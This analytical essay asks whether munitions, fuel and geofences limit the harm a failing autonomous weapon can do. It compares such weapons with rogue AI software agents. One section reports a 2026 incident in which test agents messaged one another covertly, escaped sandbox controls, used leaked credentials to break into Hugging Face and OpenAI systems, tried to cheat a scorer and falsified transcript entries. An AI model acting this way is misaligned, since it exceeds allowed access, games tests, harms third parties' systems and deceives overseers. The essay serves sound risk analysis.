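# Munitions, fuel and geofences as limits on the harm a failing autonomous weapon can do

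## What limits a weapon once it stops doing what its operators intended?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. It carries a fixed load of munitions and a finite supply of fuel or battery power. Many designs add a geofence, a programmed boundary beyond which the weapon should not travel or fire. Some writers conclude from these limits that a malfunctioning weapon can do only so much harm, unlike a software agent that can copy itself across computer networks. Whether they are right depends on how each limit works and what kind of failure it has to contain.

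### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". To engage a target is to attack it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 revision left the definition nearly unchanged. It dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but still defines an operator as a person.

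This definition depends on who picks the target, regardless of the weapon's size, price or sophistication, so a cheap drone may qualify while a stealth bomber with a crew does not.

When the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), states had not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons. The American definition is also in dispute. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on these weapons, and Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the new version would prevent fratricide, or mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should also cover the software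 that assigns targets to drones, because the lethal decision happens there. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for only an update.

The dispute over how broadly to define a weapon affects which limits apply. Targeting software carries no munitions or fuel of its own and can use only the munitions of the drones it commands. The argument that harm is limited is therefore easiest to make for weapons in the narrower sense, machines that carry their own munitions.

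### Three kinds of human control

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a Center for a New American Security report, Scharre (2016) sorted human control over machines into three kinds that differ in how soon a person can stop a machine that has gone wrong.

Under semi-autonomous control, the machine performs one task, stops, and waits for a person to approve the next. A typical drone strike in the war in Ukraine works this way. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a single small attack drone, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. If that drone hits the wrong house, the next one still needs its own pilot and the commander's approval. A weapon under this kind of control is not autonomous, but Scharre uses it as the standard for judging weapons under other kinds of control.

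The Department of Defense also counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, although they find their own way to the target after launch, because a person chose the target beforehand. The crew must follow procedures that make it likely that only the target is in the seeker's field of view when the seeker switches on. Human approval limits how many of these attacks take place but does much less to control an attack already under way.

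Under supervised control, a weapon keeps operating unless a person steps in. The Phalanx gun on American warships, for example, finds and tracks incoming missiles by radar and in automatic mode fires without waiting for anyone, though the crew can order it to stop. Pentagon policy exempts supervised weapons of this sort from its special senior review if they defend ships, vehicles or bases against fast or massed attacks and fire only at objects, not people. Militaries leave the firing to the machine because attacks come too quickly for a person to approve each shot, but that speed also leaves the supervisor little time to notice a mistake. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car, where a steering wheel helps an attentive driver at walking pace but gives an inattentive driver in dense motorway traffic only the illusion of control.

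Under full autonomy, nobody can watch the machine and correct it in time. Scharre's everyday example is a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner learns how it behaved only after coming home. At the time, he wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". Ten years later, Bondar and Mande describe Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous, but they also write that no one has yet fielded a drone that handles everything from navigation to strike by itself. The V2U is therefore perhaps best described as close to full autonomy. Landmines are a much older and simpler example. Nobody supervises them once they are laid, and they explode under whoever steps on them. The American directive does not cover mines.

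The kind of control a weapon is under does not depend on how sophisticated it is. No one can correct a mine, which is one of the simplest weapons, while a very complex aircraft may require a human decision before every shot.

### Failure, and what causes it

A weapon fails when its behaviour departs from what its operators intended, whatever the cause and even if nothing has broken. Scharre observes that automated systems do precisely what their programmers wrote, which is a virtue only while the situation is the one the programmers had in mind. UNIDIR similarly notes that a failing system may go on functioning, but in a very altered way. Limits such as munitions, fuel and geofences matter most in this kind of failure. A drone with a dead engine falls out of the sky and stops attacking, whereas a drone whose engine, gun and steering all work but whose target data are wrong can go on attacking.

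Most failures harm nobody, and UNIDIR's paper reserves the word "accident" for those that do. The Pentagon's term for the harmful kind is "unintended engagement", which covers attacks on people or objects that the commanders or operators did not mean to attack, as well as civilian harm beyond what the law of war allows. The 2012 wording referred to force "resulting in damage", but under the 2023 wording, force against the wrong people seems to count even if the shot misses. The policy adds that reducing such attacks to an acceptable level does not mean never firing.

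The causes fall roughly into five groups:

- Malfunction: a part breaks, wears out or freezes.
- Software error: programmers leave mistakes in the code, at an industry average of 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines by the estimate that Scharre cites.
- Unexpected surroundings: the weapon meets conditions that nobody tested, as when, in Scharre's account, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers on crossing the international date line.
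- Enemy interference: an opponent hacks the weapon, jams its communications, sends it false signals (spoofing) or learns its predictable reactions and exploits them.
- Human error: operators misread the machine, as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 did in 2009 after ice had blocked their airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disengaged; all 228 people on board died.

Testing reduces these causes but does not eliminate them. Scharre reports that the most rigorous testing has cut software errors to 0.1–0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate the F-35 fighter, which runs on more than 20 million lines, would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but nobody could identify the harmful ones in advance.

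Systems that learn from data can also fail in unexpected ways. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed in 2015 that image-recognition networks that usually do as well as people could label patterns of static or wavy lines as animals with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Scharre worries less that the networks made mistakes than that no person would make such mistakes, so no operator would think to guard against them.

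### Physical limits and imposed limits

According to Scharre, operators control an autonomous machine by predicting what it will do, so that they use it only where it will behave as intended, and by correcting it when it doesn't. By the time a weapon attacks the wrong target, prediction has already failed. If nobody can correct the weapon in time, only limits on the weapon itself, such as its munitions, fuel and geofence, can limit the harm.

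Four limits on a failing weapon come up often. Ammunition is the number of shots or munitions on board, which soldiers call magazine depth; a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it strikes, has a magazine depth of one. Endurance is how long the weapon can keep moving or searching before its fuel or battery runs out. Range is how far it can travel in that time, and the reach of anything it fires adds to that distance. A geofence is a line on a digital map. The weapon's software compares its position with the line and, if everything works, turns the weapon round or withholds fire.

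Ammunition, endurance and range are physical limits, which hold whatever the software does. A gun with no cartridges cannot fire, however badly its targeting program has gone wrong, and a hacker cannot refill a fuel tank from a distance. A geofence is an imposed limit, which holds only while some device or program works. It needs a correct position, an intact map and software that compares the two and acts on the result. Recall signals and timers that switch a weapon off after a set period are also imposed limits.

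Human supervision also depends on working equipment. A supervisor can stop a weapon only if a display shows what is happening, a link carries the order and a mechanism carries it out. Two of the causes of failure on the Pentagon's list, communications breakdown and enemy jamming, can cut that link just as the weapon starts to malfunction. A weapon that has run out of munitions cannot fire, whether or not the link works.

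A drone's fuel can set both an imposed limit and a physical one. Suppose its program turns it for home when half its fuel is gone. Half the tank is then the imposed limit on how far out it can go, and the full tank is the physical limit. If the program fails, the drone can fly about twice as far from its base as its operators planned, because it no longer saves fuel for the return. Any estimate of how far a stray drone could get has to assume it uses the full tank.

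Physical limits also hold only under certain conditions, though these involve people and supplies more than code. A magazine limits a weapon only until someone reloads it. A gun that defends a base may run on mains electricity, in which case endurance hardly limits it, although it can't leave the base.

### Damage potential

Scharre defines damage potential as how much damage a failing system could do before a person could correct it. In his fuller account of the consequences of failure, the damage may also end because the system stops operating, as it might when it runs out of munitions or fuel. Scharre divides risk into probability and consequence. Damage potential concerns only consequence, so it does not depend on how often a weapon fails.

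He names five factors. The first is the hazard of the armament, which depends on the target and the surroundings as well as the explosive. A 2,000-pound bomb is more dangerous than a taser, a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars, and either does more harm in a city than in an empty sea. The other factors are the time from failure to correction, the speed at which the weapon attacks, the number of munitions it carries and its geographic reach.

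Three of Scharre's factors can be combined in a simple formula, though he does not give one himself. If a weapon has M rounds in its magazine, fires r shots per second and is stopped t seconds after it fails, the number of shots it can fire in that time is the smaller of M and r × t. A gun with 1,000 rounds that fires 50 a second empties its magazine in 20 seconds. A supervisor who stops it after 10 seconds prevents half the rounds from being fired, but one who takes 30 seconds prevents none. With a drone that carries four missiles and can launch one a minute, the same 30-second delay allows only one launch. For a fast weapon, then, the magazine may be the only effective limit, while for a slow one the human supervisor is the main limit, provided that the communications link holds.

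The armament's hazard determines how much harm each shot can do, and the weapon's geographic reach determines which people and objects are close enough to be harmed. A geofence, if it works, reduces that reach.

Scharre compares an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of ordnance with a small quadcopter carrying a pistol. He supposes that both are fully autonomous and unsupervised, so human correction would come too late for either, and the difference in the harm they can do comes from their payload and range. If the quadcopter misidentifies a target, it fires a few pistol shots, whereas the bomber could drop the equivalent of twenty 2,000-pound bombs. A navigation fault could put those bombs on another continent.

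The bomber's ammunition limit is as physical as the quadcopter's, and a software error cannot give it more than twenty bombs, but that limit is still very high. The comparison also considers only one weapon of each type, whereas Scharre's report has a separate measure, aggregate damage potential, for all the weapons of one type operating at the same time.

Do munitions, fuel, range and programmed boundaries limit the harm an autonomous weapon can do after it fails, and by how much? Do limits that hold for a single weapon still hold when a whole fleet fails at once, or when the weapons exchange data and act as a swarm?

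## Why is a rogue weapon thought less dangerous than a rogue software agent?

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, judged a program that has escaped human control far more dangerous than a weapon that has done the same. They were writing mainly to warn governments about military AI cyber agents, programs that plan and carry out attacks on computer systems without human direction. They expected states to aim such programs at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening those services gives a government leverage over its rivals.

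Their argument rests on four premises:

1. A weapon depends on fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and can do only so much damage before they run out.
2. A weapon cannot make copies of itself.
3. Software needs no fuel, munitions or maintenance, and it can copy itself onto other machines.
4. Once copies have spread across many networks, nobody can stop the agent by seizing one machine or cutting one link, and the surviving copies can replace the lost ones.

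Dubber and Lazar conclude that a single rogue weapon is "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophic loss of control, whereas rogue software could grow from a local breakout into a global emergency. They call self-directed replication the decisive difference between the two cases, so their argument depends on weapons being unable to reproduce, though they never say this outright. They rely on Scharre's later book, *Army of None*, for the claim that software needs no supplies.

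An industrial accident can still kill thousands of people, as the gas leak at Bhopal did in 1984. Dubber and Lazar take their definition of catastrophe from the jurist Richard Posner, who put the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 near the bottom of the scale. So although they claim that the harm has a ceiling, a failing weapon could kill a great many people and still fall short of what they call catastrophic.

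### Weapons and their supply lines

Dubber and Lazar support the premise about supplies with a single weak citation, to Nohel, Stodola and colleagues (2025), *Challenges Associated with the Deployment of Autonomous Reconnaissance Systems on Future Battlefields*. The paper proposes a system in which ground and air reconnaissance robots work together. Its abstract calls long-term sustainability a key requirement for planning and controlling such robots, which supports the general point that military robots need supplies. The abstract mentions neither ammunition nor the damage a robot could do after its operators lost control of it.

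Better evidence has appeared since. *The Emerging Role of UGVs*, published in the defence magazine European Security & Defence in March 2026, reports that armed unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) still depend on people for maintenance and ammunition resupply, and calls this a critical, unresolved limitation. *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations* (Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček, 2026) lists endurance among the constraints on using UGVs in direct combat, alongside mobility, control links and electronic warfare.

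Today's ground robots do depend on people for resupply, but engineers regard this as a defect and are trying to remove it. According to European Security & Defence, most of the ground robots that Russia and Ukraine now field are light supply carriers. If such carriers come to load armed robots without a soldier's help, nobody will be there to refuse a reload to a robot whose targeting has failed. The depot would still run out eventually, but it holds far more ammunition than a robot's magazine.

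The three supplies also run out at different speeds. A gun may empty its magazine in seconds and a drone may use up its battery within an hour, but most weapons can go for days or weeks without maintenance, so the need for maintenance does little to limit a failure that lasts a few hours.

Limits on fuel and ammunition offer little reassurance about the largest weapons, because a single nuclear missile can cause a catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar reply that physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm from strategic weapons, and that nuclear-armed states have publicly said they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. This reassurance depends on imposed limits and a policy preference rather than on fuel and ammunition.

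### One weapon against many copies

Dubber and Lazar concede that an AI model running in one rack of a data centre is as fragile as a single autonomous weapon, because somebody can switch off the rack. Their contrast between weapons and software agents therefore depends entirely on copying, because they compare one weapon with a program that already has many copies.

A rogue weapon and a rogue program look more alike when compared in equal numbers. One weapon and one program running in one server rack are both easy to stop once somebody notices the failure. A program with a thousand copies is better compared with a thousand weapons that share a fault. Dubber and Lazar's conclusion covers only a "single rogue platform", so it should not reassure anyone about a fleet.

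Dubber and Lazar also admit that a widely scattered model would work badly. A large AI model runs on many processors that must constantly exchange data. If the processors are in different countries on unreliable connections, delays and limited bandwidth slow the model down and make it harder to hide. They regard these as engineering problems that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. They may be right, but this was a forecast, and at the time they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyber weapon.

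### What a software agent depends on

An AI agent consists of a model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights, and a program that lets the model run commands on a computer. The agent depends on at least four things, so the claim that software needs no supplies is only partly true.

A model can't act without processors to run it, which is as physical a limit as a weapon's fuel supply. Unlike the weapon, though, a software agent can resupply itself by breaking into other people's computers and using their processors. Dubber and Lazar point out that existing malware already installs itself selectively on idle clusters of graphics processors or neglected cryptocurrency farms.

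Credentials such as passwords, keys and access tokens determine which computers will accept an agent's commands. Their owner can cancel them remotely, which isn't possible with a cartridge. But the owner has to know which ones the agent holds, and an agent that loses one may find another.

Companies that test risky agents run them in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with little or no network access. A sandbox is the closest software equivalent of a geofence, and both are limits that people impose.

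A rogue software agent can keep running until somebody notices it and cancels its credentials, closes its connection or switches off its processors. Dubber and Lazar argue that the size of a model's files wouldn't necessarily expose it while it copied itself, citing data breaches, including those at the insurer Anthem and the telephone company AT&T, in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without timely detection. These breaches show that large files can slip out, but not quite that a copied model could stay hidden afterwards, because the copy would have to run on somebody's expensive processors, and the owner may well notice that they are busy.

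A software agent has no equivalent of a gun's magazine, which caps the number of shots however late the supervisor reacts. The number of harmful actions the agent can take is its speed multiplied by the time until it stops, so the damage it can do depends far more on how quickly people respond.

### Can AI software copy itself?

Ordinary software has copied itself for decades. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya were each only a few hundred kilobytes long and could not adapt to what they encountered, yet in 2017 they spread around the world and caused more than $14 billion in damage, according to a figure Dubber and Lazar cite.

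Copying an AI model is much harder than copying a worm. A worm of a few hundred kilobytes fits on almost any computer, whereas a leading model is enormous and needs powerful processors. An agent would have to obtain its own weights, move them out undetected, find processors that can run them, start the copy, and keep it running while defenders searched for it.

Dubber and Lazar cite a December 2024 preprint by Xudong Pan and colleagues, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, as evidence that models might copy themselves. They use it to support a fairly modest point, that an agent could come to copy itself as a means to some other goal. The title makes a stronger claim, but a model that copies itself onto a machine provided by the experimenters has completed only the easier steps. It hasn't had to steal processors or get past defenders.

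*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. It reports that by February 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Copying a model to a stranger's computers and keeping it running there would take a skilled programmer much longer, so by that measure it still seemed beyond what agents could do reliably. But the report also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so testing could miss a dangerous ability before release.

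Dubber and Lazar thought existing AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of a cyberattack, but could not yet reliably run a long operation from start to finish without a person directing it. Thirteen months after their paper, a large group of agents accidentally carried out roughly that kind of operation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, but nobody had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, so the break-in was a failure by the definition used for weapons.

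Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident came out on August 26. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the intrusion and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI.

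OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests and meant each to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Between July 8 and July 13, the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

The dates below come from OpenAI's accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
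|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, shuts it down and revokes their credentials |
| July 7 | The tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet |
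| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it begins to stop test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and takes its first containment measures |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained complete control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, where they had administrator access to a research cluster by July 19. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

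The first containment measures came nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, and a week after the attack there had ended. OpenAI's alarms had worked better than its response to them. Staff or monitoring tools had noticed signs of trouble three times before the attack, but each time the testing continued or soon resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The equivalent for a supervised weapon would be a crew that saw the wrong target on its display and let the gun keep firing.

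OpenAI learned of its own responsibility partly by chance. Simon Willison, a software developer, pieced together a chronology from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). According to Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigators had found, and learned that they had already been cancelled.

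OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring system, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had not been running such monitors on these tests. The estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitoring afterwards with this incident in mind.

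Software can also interfere with the evidence people need to catch it, whereas a gun with a stuck trigger may be hard to stop but does not falsify its own log. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in roughly 7 percent of the agent transcripts they evaluated, where the agent had run a different command from the one it appeared to run. All the cases were small.

The sandbox did poorly too. OpenAI tightened its controls on July 5 and 6, but agents were back on the internet by July 8, a day after the tests resumed. A drone usually crosses its geofence because of a wrong position reading or a software error. These agents were looking for a way out, because many had impossible tasks and were trying to find a way to cheat. Rebuilding the internal service also didn't remove what the model had learned. OpenAI notes that the agents that restored the message exchange came from a model that had trained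 while the earlier exchange was available.

The need for credentials slowed the agents only briefly. On July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed in public, and passed them to the others. The agents collected many more inside Hugging Face. Cancelling a credential works, but each system an agent enters may contain credentials for the next.

Computing power still limited the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, though they do not know why the runs ended. The number of agents had grown on July 10 and 11 because OpenAI had launched more of them. The agents pooled computing power across separate runs, but OpenAI supplied all of it. The company's summary of the incident describes no agent copying the model to an outside computer, and OpenAI was able to stop the test runs and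 quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible. Dubber and Lazar concede that this situation, in which a model still runs on its owner's machines, is fragile.

The agents' aim also limited the harm. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). If a state had built the agents to shut down a power grid, the same access would presumably have led to much more harm. This kind of luck is less likely with a weapon, because its munitions destroy whatever they hit, whatever the reason for the mistake.

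Dubber and Lazar expected the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle to get far without supervision. The OpenAI agents in this incident were brittle. They got in one another's way, and one dropped its doubts about an unauthorised step as soon as another posted "GO". The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not perform the check they were trying to get around. They still ran code on 41 servers, so brittleness seems a poor guarantee against harm.

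Wijk and colleagues' figures for the number of agents have some independent support, while the dates of discovery and containment depend mainly on OpenAI's own account. The investigators took no payment and spent six days at the company, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and its response to the incident was outside their remit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI also asked them to look only at July 7 to 13.

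### A difference of kind or of degree

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one, and that they can lose it through disruption alone, without any machine taking over. On this view, a gun that fires on its own crew would be a loss of control for the crew, even if the rest of the army carried on as before. This weakens any sharp distinction between an industrial accident and a loss of control, though Dubber and Lazar could answer that they meant only catastrophic losses of control.

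Chin and colleagues also mention a proposal by Charlotte Stix and her co-authors to judge loss of control by its severity and its persistence, which are useful to consider separately here.

A rogue software agent does not generally cause more severe harm than a rogue weapon. A gun can kill people within seconds, and nobody can undo that. The agents in July were active for days, but they damaged security and privacy, which the victims could largely repair by changing credentials and rebuilding servers. A cyber agent aimed at a water company could in principle attack a city's water supply, which could be far worse than a burst of gunfire.

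A failing weapon usually cannot keep operating for as long as a rogue software agent, which supports Dubber and Lazar's argument. Most weapons that move or fire stop when they run out of fuel or munitions, whether or not anyone has noticed the fault. The agents in July kept going after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and were still moving through OpenAI's network on the day the company caught them. Landmines are an exception because they burn no fuel while they wait and can remain dangerous for years, though each can explode only once.

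A single weapon and a single software agent on its owner's machines therefore differ only in degree. Each depends on something its owner supplies and stops when the supply ends. The software agent has no ammunition to run out of, so its owner has to notice the failure and act, which took OpenAI nine days.

The difference between a rogue weapon and a rogue software agent would become one of kind if an agent could find its own computing power and keep copies of itself running there, because its owner could no longer cut off its supply. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents did not get that far, but they did get past two of the barriers, network controls and credentials. Public evidence is thinnest for the remaining steps. A weapon cannot take the equivalent steps, because a software fault cannot make ammunition. That part of Dubber and Lazar's argument is sound, but it does not settle how much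 harm a weapon can do with the ammunition already on board.

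## How much harm can a runaway weapon do before its ammunition is gone?

A runaway gun is soldiers' term for a gun that keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger. The M240B, an American infantry machine gun, fires about 650 rounds a minute, so a runaway would finish a 100-round belt in a little over nine seconds. Writers on autonomous weapons have used the runaway gun as an analogy, and it can support either side of the argument, because the firing always ends but may do a lot of damage first.

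### What a crew does about a runaway gun

In many machine guns, a catch called the sear holds the bolt back against a spring. Pulling the trigger lowers the sear, and the spring drives the bolt forward. The bolt pushes a cartridge into the barrel and fires it, and some of the gas from the shot drives the bolt back again. If the gunner has released the trigger, the sear should catch the bolt. On a runaway gun the sear doesn't catch it, so the spring sends the bolt forward and the gun fires again.

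The U.S. Marine Corps' *M240B Medium Machine Gun*, a handout for new officers, gives a worn, broken or burred sear as the usual cause of a runaway gun. Wear to the notch that the sear grips can also cause it. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-22.68 Crew Served Machine Guns 5.56 mm and 7.62 mm* lists a sear installed backwards as a possible cause on the M60. On the M249, it lists carbon from burnt powder, which can weaken the push of the gas. Presumably the parts then travel back far enough to load another round but not far enough for the sear to catch them.

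*FM 23-65*, the Army's manual for its heavier .50-calibre gun, describes how to stop a runaway gun. The gunner keeps it on the target while someone twists the ammunition belt until the gun jams. The crew then waits five minutes with the cover closed, because a round left in a hot barrel can go off by itself, before clearing the gun and replacing the bad part. On the U.S. Marine Corps's M240B, the team leader breaks the belt so that the gunner can hold the aim. Crews also learn never to reload a runaway gun until it is repaired.

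A team leader who breaks the belt of a runaway M240B after four seconds stops the gun at about 43 of its 100 rounds. If nobody breaks the belt, the gunner can still hold the gun steady until the ammunition runs out, and all 100 rounds go roughly where the crew meant to shoot. On a firing range that is usually harmless. The gunner's hold on the gun probably prevents more injuries than the short belt does.

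### How far the analogy goes

Scharre used the runaway gun in his book *Army of None* (2018) to show how a machine's errors differ from a person's. James Dawes, a human rights scholar, retold the comparison for a general audience in *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban as nations pour billions* (2021). He wrote that a defective gun fires until its ammunition is gone, but its operators can break the belt or try to point it somewhere safe. He added that autonomous weapons, "by definition, have no such safeguard".

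Dawes's "by definition" goes too far, because his point holds in full only for weapons that nobody supervises. The Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, but its crew can order it to stop. The crew does give up control over aiming, though, which a machine gunner keeps.

A runaway machine gun such as the M240B fires along one line, and most of its bullets hit the ground or nothing at all. An autonomous weapon with wrong target data but working radar and motors aims every burst at something, so a hundred of its rounds are likely to do far more harm than a hundred from the M240B.

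A supervisor may also take longer to notice the fault than the crew of a runaway gun would. The crew knows something is wrong as soon as the gun fires with no finger on the trigger. An autonomous weapon is supposed to fire that way, so the supervisor has to work out from a display that the target is the wrong one. No alarm will sound if the weapon has no defect at all, a possibility that Dawes also raises.

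Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that the ammunition still runs out.

### The arithmetic for a Phalanx

A failed gun can fire at most the smaller of M and r × t shots. The later versions of Phalanx hold 1,550 rounds and fire 4,500 a minute, or 75 a second, so continuous fire would empty the magazine in just under 21 seconds.

| Supervisor stops the gun after | Rounds fired | Share of the magazine |
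|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 75 | 5% |
| 5 seconds | 375 | 24% |
| 10 seconds | 750 | 48% |
| 15 seconds | 1,125 | 73% |
| 21 seconds or more | 1,550 | 100% |

Five seconds would be quick for a person to notice the mistake, decide that it is one and reach the control, but the weapon would have fired 375 rounds by then.

The first Phalanx guns held 989 rounds and fired 3,000 a minute, so they could fire continuously for about 20 seconds. Newer guns hold 1,550 rounds but fire 4,500 a minute, so they run out in about the same time. The supervisor of a newer gun therefore has about as long to react as before, but the gun can fire 561 more rounds before it is empty.

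A Phalanx can engage far fewer wrong targets than it has rounds, because it fires in bursts and needs many rounds for one target. If it fired 100 rounds at each wrong target, a full magazine would be enough for 15, and the gun would need some extra time to swing from one to the next. There would also have to be 15 objects nearby that the gun misidentified as missiles, and in an empty sea there might be none.

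So the number of wrong engagements is the smallest of three quantities:

- the number of engagements that the magazine allows;
- the rate of engagements multiplied by the time until somebody stops the weapon;
- the number of objects within reach that the weapon mistakes for targets.

Scharre's five factors cover the last of these only indirectly, through the surroundings and the weapon's geographic reach. It depends on who is nearby rather than on the weapon itself, and operators can keep it low by choosing where to switch the weapon on.

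### Four weapons that hunt radars

Scharre tested his idea of damage potential on four weapons that attack enemy radars. He supposed that all four used the same seeker and targeting program, and that the program began to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. Two of the weapons exist, and the other two, both drones that return to base, were hypothetical when he wrote. He did not say how many missiles the drones carried, so the table's figure of six is an assumption.

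| Weapon | What a person decides | Munitions | Most wrong targets after one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | To fire at a known or likely radar | 1 | 1 |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | To search an area | 1 | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous drone | To approve each target | 6 | 1 |
| Fully autonomous drone | To send it on a mission | 6 | 6 |

A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and can search very little, so it can hit a wrong target only if that target is in its narrow field of view while the seeker is on. If the missile hits a friendly radar, the crew can choose not to fire its remaining missiles.

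Like the HARM, the Harpy can destroy only one radar, but it is more likely to find a wrong one because it can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Scharre therefore gives it a higher damage potential than the HARM, even with a warhead of the same size. The worst case is the same for both weapons because each has a magazine depth of one, but it is more likely to happen with the Harpy once the program has failed.

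A Harpy can attack only once, which limits the harm from each munition but not from a series of launches. Suppose a unit launches one every ten minutes and learns after an hour that they are attacking the wrong radars. Six will have gone, and, as Scharre notes, recalling those still in the air may be impossible. Those six could do as much damage as an autonomous drone carrying six missiles. The operators decide on each launch separately, but this reduces the harm only if they learn of the first mistake in time to stop later launches.

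The semi-autonomous drone sends target data to a controller, perhaps with a picture, and waits. Each wrong approval releases one missile, and Scharre expects the controller to correct for the fault afterwards or stop the mission. This works if the controller can see that the target is wrong. A controller who has only the drone's label, and trusts it, might approve firing all six missiles.

Nobody gets that chance with the fully autonomous drone. It could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles, so the number it carries is the only firm limit on how many targets it could hit. Scharre's ranking of the four is therefore sound, but the two drones differ in potential harm only to the extent that the controller can spot a mistake.

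A HARM can hit only one target, which limits the harm from a mistaken launch. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 pilot fired a HARM at a radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The radar belonged to an American Patriot air defence battery. The missile damaged the radar and hurt nobody. The cause was the pilot's mistake rather than a fault in the missile's seeker, but the same limit applied.

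### The gun at Lohatla

On October 12, 2007, a GDF-005, a Swiss-designed anti-aircraft gun with two 35 mm barrels, killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the South African army's training ground at Lohatla. The accident often comes up in discussions of runaway robot weapons. Published accounts disagree on what ended the firing.

Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) repeated a Saturday Star report that a cannon had swung about wildly and sprayed hundreds of half-kilogram explosive shells. According to the report, a female officer tried and failed to stop the gun, which stopped firing only after it had emptied its twin 250-round magazines. IOL's *9 killed in army horror* gave a similar account.

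Four days after the accident, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a quite different account. He said eight guns stood 20 metres apart in a line facing north, firing at ground targets 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. The repaired gun then swung all the way to the left, along the line, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reported that he said the burst lasted one-eighth of a second.

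The figure of an eighth of a second can't be right. Firing 15 to 20 shots in that time would mean 7,200 to 9,600 rounds a minute from a single barrel, and a GDF barrel fires about 550. At that rate, 15 to 20 shots take about two seconds. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) compounded the error by combining the two stories, reporting that the gun fired for an eighth of a second "before it ran out of ammo and fell silent". Each barrel would have fired about one shell in that time.

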